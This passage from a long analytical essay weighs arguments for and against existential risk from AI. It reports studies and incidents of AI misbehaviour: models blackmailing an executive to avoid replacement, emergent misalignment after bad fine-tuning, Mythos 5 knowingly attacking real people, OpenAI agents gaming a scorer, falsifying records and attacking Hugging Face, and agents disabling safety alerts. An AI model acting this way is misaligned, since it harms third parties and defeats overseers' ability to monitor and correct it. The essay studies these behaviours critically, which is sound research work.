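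Dung argues that even strong internalism would not protect us. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person can exist, but they say that the professor is not making genuine moral judgements. In the same way, a machine could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and internalism would imply only that the machine had not made a genuine moral judgement.

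The philosopher Peter Railton offers a hypothesis that is harder to dismiss. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so a machine with broad abilities might also acquire some moral sensitivity. Dung answers that moral ability is different from moral motivation. That is a good answer if machines would acquire only the ability, but they might also acquire the motivation, depending on how training turns out. Dung notes that developers can train systems to excel at almost any score they choose, even a pointless one, but leaves open whether this would work for the very wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

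Müller and Cannon are therefore right that a fixed goal is an extra assumption. People's goals change, and a trained system's goals might change too. But a system that revises its goals is not necessarily safe, because the new ones may not be better. Häggström suggests imagining that a system's goal changes over time until it settles. If it could settle on any of several goals, developers have to find out which are good and start the system with a goal close enough to a good one.

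### One agent or many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to the idea of a single agent. The rational agent of AI theory began as an idealised model of a human decision-maker. Researchers removed the human values and weaknesses but kept what Drexler calls a "mind-shaped slot", the assumption that a central mind guides what an individual does.

Drexler thinks several assumptions from biology remain: that an advanced AI will exist as an individual, learn from its own experience, develop by modifying itself, run continuously and pursue goals in the world. Animals have to do most of these things, but developers can train a model on pooled data, copy it to a thousand machines, run it for one job and then stop it. Bostrom warns that human minds are a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds, and Drexler responds that minds of any kind are a tiny cluster in the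 larger space of possible intelligent systems.

Drexler's alternative is a large collection of AI services. One might translate, another design spacecraft, and others would develop new services. Together they could do whatever a superintelligent agent could do, including speeding up AI research. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay in his newsletter AI Prospects, he describes how such services could run a large project. Competing systems propose plans and criticise each other's. People choose among the plans with AI advice, and specialised systems carry out limited tasks on fixed budgets while others monitor the results.

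Drexler accepts instrumental convergence for systems that persistently pursue an unlimited goal. But a system that has to finish an assignment on time and within budget does better by using fewer resources.

He also answers a mathematical argument for expecting agents. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. This does not imply that any highly capable AI must be a relentless maximiser, because even a program that does nothing meets the conditions. So does a program that acts only once, since it has no chance to be inconsistent. And a group of agents need not maximise anything as a group, even if each member does.

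The usual reply is that people will build agents anyway because they are useful. Someone who wants to make money would rather give the whole job to one system than approve every step, and a company that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Drexler thinks competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, because services can provide the results they want. But he concedes that so many people want to build artificial general intelligence that they probably will unless someone actively prevents them. He also says AI services would make it easier to build, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

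AI agents have spread since he wrote that. In issue 441 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2026) expects the internet to become an ecology of humans, AI agents and data-collecting programs. The popularity of agents suggests that people do want systems that can work through many steps without supervision, but it does not show that these agents have lasting goals of their own, or that the most capable AI will be a single agent.

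Drexler even sees the trend as support for his view, because many of these products are workflows in which several components cooperate on a limited task. In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) also reject the idea of one giant mind improving itself. They expect advanced AI to consist of many systems that interact socially and are closely entangled with people.

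Having many components does not by itself make a system safe. Suppose the fertiliser operation uses one AI system to propose plans, another to criticise them and a third to carry them out. If the critic checks only whether a plan will produce the promised number of tonnes, the three systems will still divert the drinking water. A critic that checks for harm to people could stop the plan, and so could a person who reads it and has the authority to refuse. Drexler himself warns that combinations of services could behave like a dangerous agent without anyone intending it.

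His criticism still narrows the argument considerably. A highly capable system does not have to be a unified, persistent agent, so anyone who predicts a takeover by such an agent has to explain why people would build one or how it would emerge from simpler parts. The demand for agents is part of an explanation, but a company can want a system that works unsupervised for a week without wanting one that pursues a goal indefinitely.

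### "It would know what we meant"

A machine able to outwit humanity could surely tell that people who ordered fertiliser did not want to die of thirst. Müller and Cannon mention that Yampolskiy calls this puzzle the "singularity paradox", in which people fear machines that are superintelligent yet too stupid to have common sense.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that a superintelligent AI would know that people objected to being wiped out. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes two opposite errors. Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits to machines, for example by predicting that AI systems will take revenge for unpaid work. Mechanomorphism is assuming that AI must be cold and mechanical, for example by imagining a system that wipes out humanity like a runaway lawnmower, without realising that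 anyone would mind. Yudkowsky and Soares reject both arguments, even though they also expect superintelligent AI to be disastrous. They add that one story can contain both errors, as *The Matrix* does when its supposedly unfeeling machines are disgusted by human emotion.

They worry that the system would know what people wanted and not act on it. Humans can do this too. A tax adviser may know exactly what parliament meant by a rule and still use a loophole in it.

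Dung's machine examples are game-playing systems that found ways to collect points without playing as their designers intended, in some cases by moving in circles indefinitely. They show that training can make a system very good at raising a score that doesn't capture what its designers wanted. The systems presumably had no idea what the designers intended, so they aren't examples of a machine knowingly ignoring an intention. Telling such a system what the designers meant would not change how it scores points.

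Suppose the fertiliser system correctly predicts that people will object to losing their water. Even if its objective counts only tonnes of fertiliser, the prediction is useful, because people who object may close the valves. The system could use its understanding of people to hide the diversion until they can no longer reverse it. If its objective also gave weight to their objections, the same prediction would count against diverting the water. A better understanding of human wishes can therefore make a system either safer or more dangerous.

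The objection does defeat some stories about AI, such as those in which a superintelligence misunderstands a plain instruction. Such a mistake becomes less plausible the more capable the system is. Developers might also be able to use the system's knowledge of what people want. Drexler proposes training separate models to predict human approval and using them to guide other systems. That should be easier than writing down everything people value, but developers would still have to make sure that the predictions control what the other systems do and remain accurate for plans unlike any that people have judged before.

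Avoiding the two errors Yudkowsky and Soares describe, likening AI to a person and likening it to a lawnmower, does not justify their conclusion that AI is much more likely to be indifferent to humanity and to kill people as a side effect or as a step toward another goal. A machine that resembles neither might still reliably do what people ask, depending on how its training shaped it.

### Whether the danger requires consciousness

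In 1989 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov called it ridiculous to think a computer would ever beat him. He said no program would surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. In 1996 he won a match against IBM's computer Deep Blue, but one of its pawn sacrifices struck him as "a wonderful and extremely human move", and he lost to it the following year.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Kasparov's expectation of chess computers as an example of mechanomorphism. He expected a machine to play like a human without the inspired moves, but Deep Blue found those moves by searching an enormous number of positions. A human player who stopped enjoying chess or wanting to prove themselves would probably play worse, but Deep Blue played well without ever having those motives.

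The risk argument does not depend on consciousness either, because its premises concern what a system can do and how it chooses its actions. If two fertiliser systems ran the same program and sent the same commands to the same valves, people would lose their drinking water in both cases, even if only one of the systems had experiences. In a passage that Müller and Cannon quote, Bostrom takes no position on whether a superintelligence would be conscious, although he says the answer might matter greatly for moral questions.

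Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, argues that experience matters for the risk as well. He accepts ordinary fears about AI, such as efficient killer drones and misread X-rays, but thinks a special fear of superintelligence makes sense only if there is "something it is like" to be the system, the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase for having experiences. In Rao's view, words such as "intelligence" and "intention" need a subject with experiences before anyone can meaningfully speak of a "super" version. He says people skip that step and extend whatever they can measure, such as how many moves ahead a program looks. By that standard, a printed bus timetable that covers a thousand moves is smarter than anyone who cannot memorise it.

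Rao leaves open the possibility that machines could have experiences. He imagines replacing a salamander's brain cells one by one with silicon circuits and finds no good reason to think that its experience must disappear. A robot with a body and a location might learn to distinguish itself from the world, as a growing child does. He thinks a model trained on text and images from the internet could not learn this, because that material is a jumble of records rather than a coherent world. He still thinks that ever building an AI that deserves special fear is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

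The bus timetable example shows that a high score on one measure is not general ability, so anyone who claims that a system could outplan humanity has to show that it can plan well in many different areas. But researchers can test this by observing what the system does. If some dangerous ability required consciousness, a system without consciousness would lack that ability, and tests could show this without anyone settling what consciousness is.

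Rao gives no convincing reason to think that planning, persuasion or weapon design requires experience. In a comment below his essay, a reader asks about future robots that can understand their situation, make plans and invent technology. The reader asks whether Rao thinks that nobody will ever build them, that they would not want to crush humanity, or that they would be unable to. Rao's remark about ghosts suggests the first answer, but he does not show that such robots are impossible.

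Rao's distinction between ordinary and special fears also matters less than it seems, because his examples of ordinary technological risks include nuclear weapons, which he says can end the world. An AI system with no inner life could be an ordinary risk in this sense and still be an existential one.

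## Checking the argument against systems trained on human text

Omohundro and Bostrom made their arguments before large language models existed, and they imagined systems whose goals could be almost anything. Today's AI systems learned much of what they can do from human writing, which could make their goals less arbitrary. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, argue that this undermines much of the classic argument but leaves other reasons to worry.

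### What training copies and what it rewards

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers that takes in a piece of text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. In pretraining, a computer runs the network over an enormous amount of text and adjusts the numbers slightly at each step so that the network gives the actual next word a higher probability. This procedure doesn't copy a brain, but people wrote the text, and a network can't predict it well without learning how people argue, apologise, flatter and beg for their lives.

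At this stage the model can continue text by any sort of author or character, such as an engineer's manual or a villain's threats. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it normally writes as one character, a helpful assistant.

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The model attempts a maths or programming problem many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. If the score depends only on the result, a method that no person would think of scores as well as a familiar one. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games and whose strategies can be hard for people to understand.

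Suppose a model tries a programming task 1,000 times. It solves the task in 200 attempts, and in 5 others it cheats by altering the test that checks its work (the numbers are invented). All 205 attempts earn the reward, so training mostly strengthens honest work. If the task is impossible, only the 5 cheating attempts earn the reward, so training strengthens only cheating.

Of the five meanings of "human-like", pretraining copies outward behaviour most directly. A model also learns to write out its reasoning much as a person would, though reinforcement learning can make that reasoning less human-like. The model can act as people do out of fear or loyalty, but its descriptions of experience are poor evidence that it has any, because its training text is full of such descriptions.

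Evolved drives are a harder case. LeCun and Zador are right that natural selection never acted on these models, but it did act on the people who wrote their training text. A model could pick up patterns of self-preservation or dominance from that text.

A model whose behavior comes mostly from imitating people should fail in familiar human ways, such as bluffing or going along with a group. The classic argument applies more directly to a model trained mostly by reward, which we should expect to cheat on whatever measures success, sometimes by methods no person would use. Most current systems have had both kinds of training, so their failures could include both kinds.

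### Whether human data makes AI safer

Salib and Goldstein say that in the strong form of the classic argument, an AI's final goal is a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. But if a model gets its abilities by imitating people, it will probably get roughly human goals too. Salib and Goldstein observe that language models seem to have vaguely human goals in conversation, and that large gains in reasoning have not turned them into maximisers of anything. They find it hard to imagine a current chatbot consuming the world to count and recount a pile of paperclips.

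This goes further than Gallow, who accepted random goals for the sake of argument, because it denies that the goals are random. It also reduces the worry about the fertiliser system, because a version built on a language model might have learned from many examples that a decent engineer stops when people are about to go thirsty.

But this norm has to survive the later training. Salib and Goldstein themselves warn that reasoning models are no longer pure imitators and that their goals may drift as training optimises them for checkable results. If the fertiliser company's reinforcement learning rewarded only tonnes produced, each successful run in which the system ignored the decent engineer's example would weaken the norm a little.

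Human writing also contains plenty of bad examples. Even setting those aside, Salib and Goldstein point out that humans are "relatively well-aligned and human-like" and still endanger humanity. Rational people and states compete for scarce resources, sometimes to the point of war. Humans and AI systems might do the same, with each side choosing cooperation or violence based on what it expects the other to do. Salib and Goldstein propose giving sufficiently capable AI systems basic legal rights, such as the rights to make contracts and hold property, to make peaceful cooperation more attractive. Their proposal makes sense only for systems with lasting interests of their own, and Boudry doubts that current products have such interests.

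A more human-like system could be worse in some respects. A paperclip maximiser might kill everyone, but it would have no reason to be cruel. A system that had absorbed spite or a desire to rule might torment people, or keep them alive under its permanent control so that it had someone to rule. Compared with the paperclip maximiser, it might be less likely to cause extinction and more likely to cause an existential catastrophe that people survive. This is speculation, but it shows that a human-like system isn't necessarily safe. However, people would probably find greed and spite easier to recognise in a machine than an aim with no human counterpart, because they have long experience of both in one another.

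### A model that expects to be replaced

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in office scenarios resembling the coffee robot's problem. In the best-known scenario, a model controls a fictional company's email. It reads that an executive is about to replace it, and other messages reveal that he is having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 attempted to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Telling the models not to do such things lowered the rate, but not to zero.

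Anthropic deliberately built the scenario so that the model had few options besides blackmail and failure, and Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. In a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed in about 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it concluded it was a test. The 96% figure therefore describes what the models did in one artificial situation and is weak evidence of how often they would do it elsewhere.

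It is also unclear why the models resorted to blackmail. Blackmail was a useful means of staying in operation, as instrumental convergence would predict. But in fiction, when a character facing a deadline discovers an affair, blackmail usually follows, so a model that simply continued the story would do the same. The harm to the executive is the same under either explanation, but offering the model an easier and less dramatic way to stay in operation could help separate them. A model that selects actions for their results should take that option, while one that follows the plot might still send the threat.

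### Bad training examples and bad characters

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A popular explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters and that a little bad training brings out a malicious one. If so, the failure comes from the models' resemblance to humans, since they would have learned the malicious character from human writing.

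Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies in *Conditional misalignment*. In one experiment, they produced fish recipes that all contained a poisonous ingredient and harmless recipes for other dishes, then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of the two. They then asked the models ordinary questions and versions of those questions related to fish or the sea. When 20% of the training recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

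Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. Even when the code made up 90% of the training data, misaligned answers to ordinary questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When they added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. Training on as many as 10,000 harmless examples afterwards did not fully remove the problem. A model can therefore pass a standard safety test and still misbehave when something in the conversation resembles the bad examples it was trained on. The researchers describe their setup as small-scale and artificial, but they note that real training data also mixes a few bad examples with many good ones.

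Other results complicate the idea of a malicious character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) endorses the idea in its title, but it reports no misaligned answers from the untouched model, between about 2% and 5% after training on insecure code, and between about 5% and 7% after an "educational" version of the training, in which users ask for insecure code in order to learn from it. If the model were inferring a malicious character from the assistant's bad intentions, the educational version should have produced fewer misaligned answers than the original training. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap, so the results show only that giving an innocent reason for the request did not visibly reduce misalignment.

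Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained the model Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples, including risky financial advice and bad medical advice. Some of the resulting models that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned AI systems. So at least some of the harmful models were not playing a character who sees himself as a villain.

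The effect also depends on superficial details. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Abhinav Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They tested it throughout with eight harmless questions, sampling 50 answers to each. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and keep the second round of risky advice from bringing it back. The researchers then found that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

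Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment but found it less robust than earlier work suggested, at least in the one model they used. These experiments are good evidence that training can change a model's conduct far outside the area that developers meant to change. They are much weaker evidence that training creates an agent with a stable aim, because a model can give harmful answers to some questions without a plan that connects them.

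### Consistent errors and random ones

A system that takes control away from humanity in pursuit of the wrong goal has to keep pushing in the same direction for a long time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how far the errors of current models are like that. They split a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their average. Suppose three heaters are meant to keep a room at 20 degrees. One always heats it to 23, so its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 0. Another heats it to 17 half the time and 23 the other half, so its average is right but its variance is 9. A third alternates between 20 and 26, so its squared bias and variance are both 9. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance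 divided by total error (squared bias plus variance), so the three heaters score 0, 1 and 1/2. A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would score near 0.

The researchers gave science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety to models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, usually sampling at least 30 answers to each question. The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy.

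Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, their bias shrank much faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the correct target before they learned to move towards it consistently. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may often resemble industrial accidents, and that AI systems are less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal.

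This counts against the assumption, sometimes part of the takeover argument, that a more capable system automatically becomes a better optimiser. But the random share of error can rise while the danger falls, or the reverse. If a model's total error drops from 100 to 10 and its squared bias from 40 to 2 (again, invented numbers), the random share rises from 60% to 80% even though both kinds of error are much smaller. Varied behaviour can also serve a single aim, as when a chess program wins by a different route each time.

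Hägele and colleagues raise the most important limitation themselves. Their tasks had clear correct answers and, they believe, no serious mistakes in the training objective. They worry that where the objective is wrong, as it is in the fertiliser system, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) reports a manual audit of 100 failed attempts by agents based on twelve models. Only 24 ended in a breakdown such as repeating the same action in a loop, and small open models accounted for 14 of those. In 72 cases the agent mishandled evidence about what its users needed. Often it replaced a documented rule with one of its own and defended its version through repeated submissions, or it ran a check that revealed the fault and never fixed it. These failures are more persistent than random noise, but persisting with a rule is very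 different from having a hidden goal. The audit covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents fail.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a more worrying kind of consistency in Anthropic's Mythos 5. During an earlier cyber test, agents running on Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into real software and created fake accounts to pressure a person to approve it. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI gave the model a summary of its actions up to that point and either let it continue or asked whether the attack would be harmful. When asked, the model would agree that the attack was harmful and then go ahead. When AISI edited the summary to make clear the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall.

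Mythos 5 often justified its actions by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated, but it never mistook simulated targets for real ones. *The Hot Mess of AI* would class such one-sided errors as bias rather than variance. AISI calls the pattern "motivated reasoning" and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models. A less dramatic explanation is that test targets usually are simulated, so a model could learn to assume that they are. That would explain why the errors run in one direction, but it would not excuse ignoring explicit evidence that a target is real. The finding is also a real example for the dispute over whether a machine "would know what we meant", since this model could state the objection to an action and still take it.

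### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is METR's account of the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff to OpenAI for six days, together with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

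The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 later took part in the attack.

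They seem to have done it mainly to learn how the test scored them. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found how to produce answers the automatic scorer would accept. But they had concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail them if they had not used the intended flaw. They spent days looking for a way around this check, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it.

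METR used AI systems to classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack when it was busiest. Ninety-seven expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping the other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60. "Motive" here is shorthand for what an agent wrote while working and what it did next. None of the listed motives is a wish to harm Hugging Face or its users, so the attack was serious unauthorised action without evident malice.

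The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, so a misunderstanding does not explain it either. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The agents had evidently absorbed some human norms, but METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what they did. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

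Much of this looks like a human team under pressure. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board. Agents divided up the work, apologised for false alarms and pressed one another to keep promises. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own result, because the others would learn something. An agent interested only in its own score would have had little reason to do that. This loyalty could come from human text or from later training, since a researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

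These sacrifices also complicate the prediction that AI systems will try to stay in operation. Some agents agreed to end their own runs early, usually after concluding that they could no longer pass. One that still had good prospects called off a similar experiment because the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit to the group. This behavior fits staying in operation as a means to an end better than it fits a drive to survive. Two-thirds of the 100 agents showed interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, which would be useful for many tasks.

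At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. Their written reasoning was about deceiving the automatic scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding work had turned off alerts meant to flag misbehaviour. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), OpenAI did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

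METR's conclusions about motives need some caution. Its staff could read only a small part of the material themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, which could make that agent look better than it was. The staff did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully, and they could not question the unreleased research model that made up about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

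The incident still supports parts of the risk argument that used to rest on thought experiments. A group of AI systems pursued an objective that left out something people cared about, worked around barriers and kept going for days, even though they could state the objection to what they were doing. Their behavior is hard to call incoherent, although much of their effort went into defeating a check that apparently did not exist.

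The incident does not show a route to extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and killing people or holding power afterwards would not have helped them do so. Many of their runs ended on 12 July, including those of the main coordinators, and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day. To threaten humanity, such a group would need an aim that outlasted the test, the ability to keep operating while people tried to stop it, and some means of killing everyone or taking control permanently. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, because that was outside the scope it had agreed with OpenAI.

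## Pathways without a goal-seeking AI

Every dangerous system described so far, including the agents that attacked Hugging Face, had an objective. But AI could also contribute to a catastrophe without any system pursuing a harmful goal of its own. People could use an obedient system as a weapon, automated systems could react to one another too quickly for anyone to correct them, or institutions could gradually stop needing people and then stop serving their interests.

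Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that AI could conceivably cause human extinction without reaching human-level or fully general intelligence. They compare it to a virus, which can destroy a much larger organism as a side effect of copying itself. The virus doesn't have to be smarter than its host, only good at getting past the immune system. They suggest that an AI technology might likewise need only one overwhelming ability, such as outperforming the world's scientists and engineers, copying itself very fast, or manipulating whole nations into giving up their resources.

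The analogy shows that one thing can destroy another without general intelligence. It is weaker evidence about AI, because people can respond to a spreading program in ways that an immune system can't, for example by cutting off the program's electricity. A technology that outperformed the world's scientists would also hardly be narrow. Critch and Krueger claim only that extinction without human-level AI is conceivable, and they thought the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity.

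### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, would cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions would weaken society over time, until a further shock caused an unrecoverable collapse.

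She sets her example in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has damaged trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this is an existential catastrophe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people riot, and distrust from years of disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments busy with crises at home can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

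Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without causing extinction or an unrecoverable loss. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a local failure can become global, but economies recovered from it, so it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent. She doesn't explain what would stop the survivors of her 2040 collapse from rebuilding over the following century, so she describes a global catastrophe that might become an existential one.

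Her distinction is about how a catastrophe develops, not who or what causes it. The 2040 scenario includes deliberate attacks, unstable automated markets and decaying institutions, any of which might do great harm on its own.

### Deliberate misuse

An AI system that does what its user asks is dangerous if the user wants to kill people. Sienicki and Sienicki note that this pathway can begin with a system working as intended, so making the system more obedient to its user would not prevent it.

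The most familiar pathway involves biological or chemical weapons. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, explain that AI could help design pathogens more lethal and transmissible than natural ones. It could also give small groups expertise they lack, as gene synthesis becomes cheaper. They cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers repurposed a drug-design system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than known ones.

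Those were only designs. Attackers would also have to produce a working weapon without anyone stopping them and release it widely enough to overwhelm medicine and quarantine, and few attackers would want to kill everyone.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell several stories in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. The stories are meant to show people who ask how this could happen, not to predict what will. In one, robotics companies are fighting their own governments, and one company secretly develops a pathogen, along with a vaccine to protect its employees and use as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails and most people die. The attackers still want some people to live, as would anyone who kills to win a war or gain power. Extinction through misuse therefore requires either attackers who want everyone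 dead, including themselves, or a weapon that kills far more people than its makers planned.

An attack that stopped short of extinction would more likely be a global catastrophe than an existential one. But misuse could also have a permanent result without killing many people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders or let a revolt succeed. A ruler with automated weapons and surveillance would depend on them much less. Most of humanity could then lose control of its future, although the ruler would not. It is doubtful whether this loss would be permanent, because the regime would have to survive its founder's death, rival states and quarrels among the people who control the machines.

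### Systems that react faster than people

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Critch and Krueger attribute this "flash crash" to competing firms' trading algorithms. They warn that unexpected interactions between algorithms could have much larger effects if AI makes such interactions possible in many areas beyond share trading.

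Suppose two hostile countries each program their drones to answer any attack with one 20% larger (the numbers are invented). After ten responses, the attacks are 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times as large as the first. If each response takes a minute, this happens in ten minutes, probably before either government has agreed on what to do. If the drones had instead answered with 20% less force, the attacks would have shrunk to 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 of their original size. In both cases the drones work as designed, and no drone has the goal of starting a war. The danger comes from how the two countries' rules interact, so engineers who tested only one country's drones might miss it.

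Critch and Tsimerman tell a similar story. Leaders in tense negotiations show how tough they are by tightening the "red lines" at which their drones attack automatically. Each counterattack crosses another red line. Leaders who want to stop the fighting find it difficult, and stopping would make them look weak to their own citizens. The drones keep fighting until the war has killed almost everyone.

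Speed explains how such a war might start, but not why it would last. Within a few days, people could recall the drones or stop supplying them, unless the machines could maintain themselves and ignore a recall. A long war would therefore require politicians who refuse to back down even as their own people die, or machines that nobody can switch off. Otherwise, the main concern is how much irreversible damage the systems could do in the minutes or hours before people intervene, since a missile strike, unlike a fall in share prices, can't be undone.

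By themselves, then, fast interactions mostly threaten recoverable harm. They could lead to extinction by setting off something else that can cause it, which might include nuclear war. They could also cause several failures at once. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions rely on the same models or infrastructure. A hospital can usually get through a power cut, but not as easily if the same fault also disabled its equipment.

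It is unclear how often to expect such failures. Critch and Krueger cite Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which implies that catastrophic failures are to be expected by default if AI turns the world into a single tightly coupled, complex system. They also cite research on highly reliable organisations, which suggests that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without incident.

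### Institutions that no longer need people

People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas are paid to supply it. Most customers can pay for it because they work. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to argue that the economy serves people largely because it depends on them. In the United States, about 60% of economic output has gone to workers for over a century.

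Kulveit and colleagues make the same argument about culture and the state. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, but also because the systems can't function without them. A government that ruins its workers, taxpayers and soldiers also weakens itself. They cite "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue. These states depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

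In one proposed pathway, AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. As wages fall, taxes come mainly from AI profits, so governments have less to lose by ignoring their citizens. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence what happens. No AI system has to seek power, because people and institutions could bring this about by following their own local incentives.

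Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments responded by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, people would become dependent on the state just as it stopped needing them.

They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. To use invented numbers, suppose the economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while people's share falls from 90% to 15%. Their income rises from 90 to 150, even though they have lost most of their influence over what the economy produces. This is relative disempowerment, and it could look like prosperity. If their share instead falls to 5%, their income drops to 50, and machines may also drive up the price of land and energy. Absolute disempowerment begins when people struggle to meet basic needs.

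The pathway could lead to extinction in the same way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes how job losses could leave people unable to afford to survive, without any single agent or event causing it. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, solar panels become more profitable than crops, owners cover the farmland with them, and most of the remaining humans starve.

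Critch and Krueger add what they call the Human Fragility Argument. Machines can work under the sea or on Mars, but people need a narrow range of air, water, temperature and food, so most large changes to the Earth would kill them. A machine economy that people could not stop would therefore probably make the Earth uninhabitable unless someone took care to prevent it. This argument has the same weakness as arguments from random goals, because nobody will pick the future of the Earth at random. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much effort people put into safety, but don't estimate how much would be enough.

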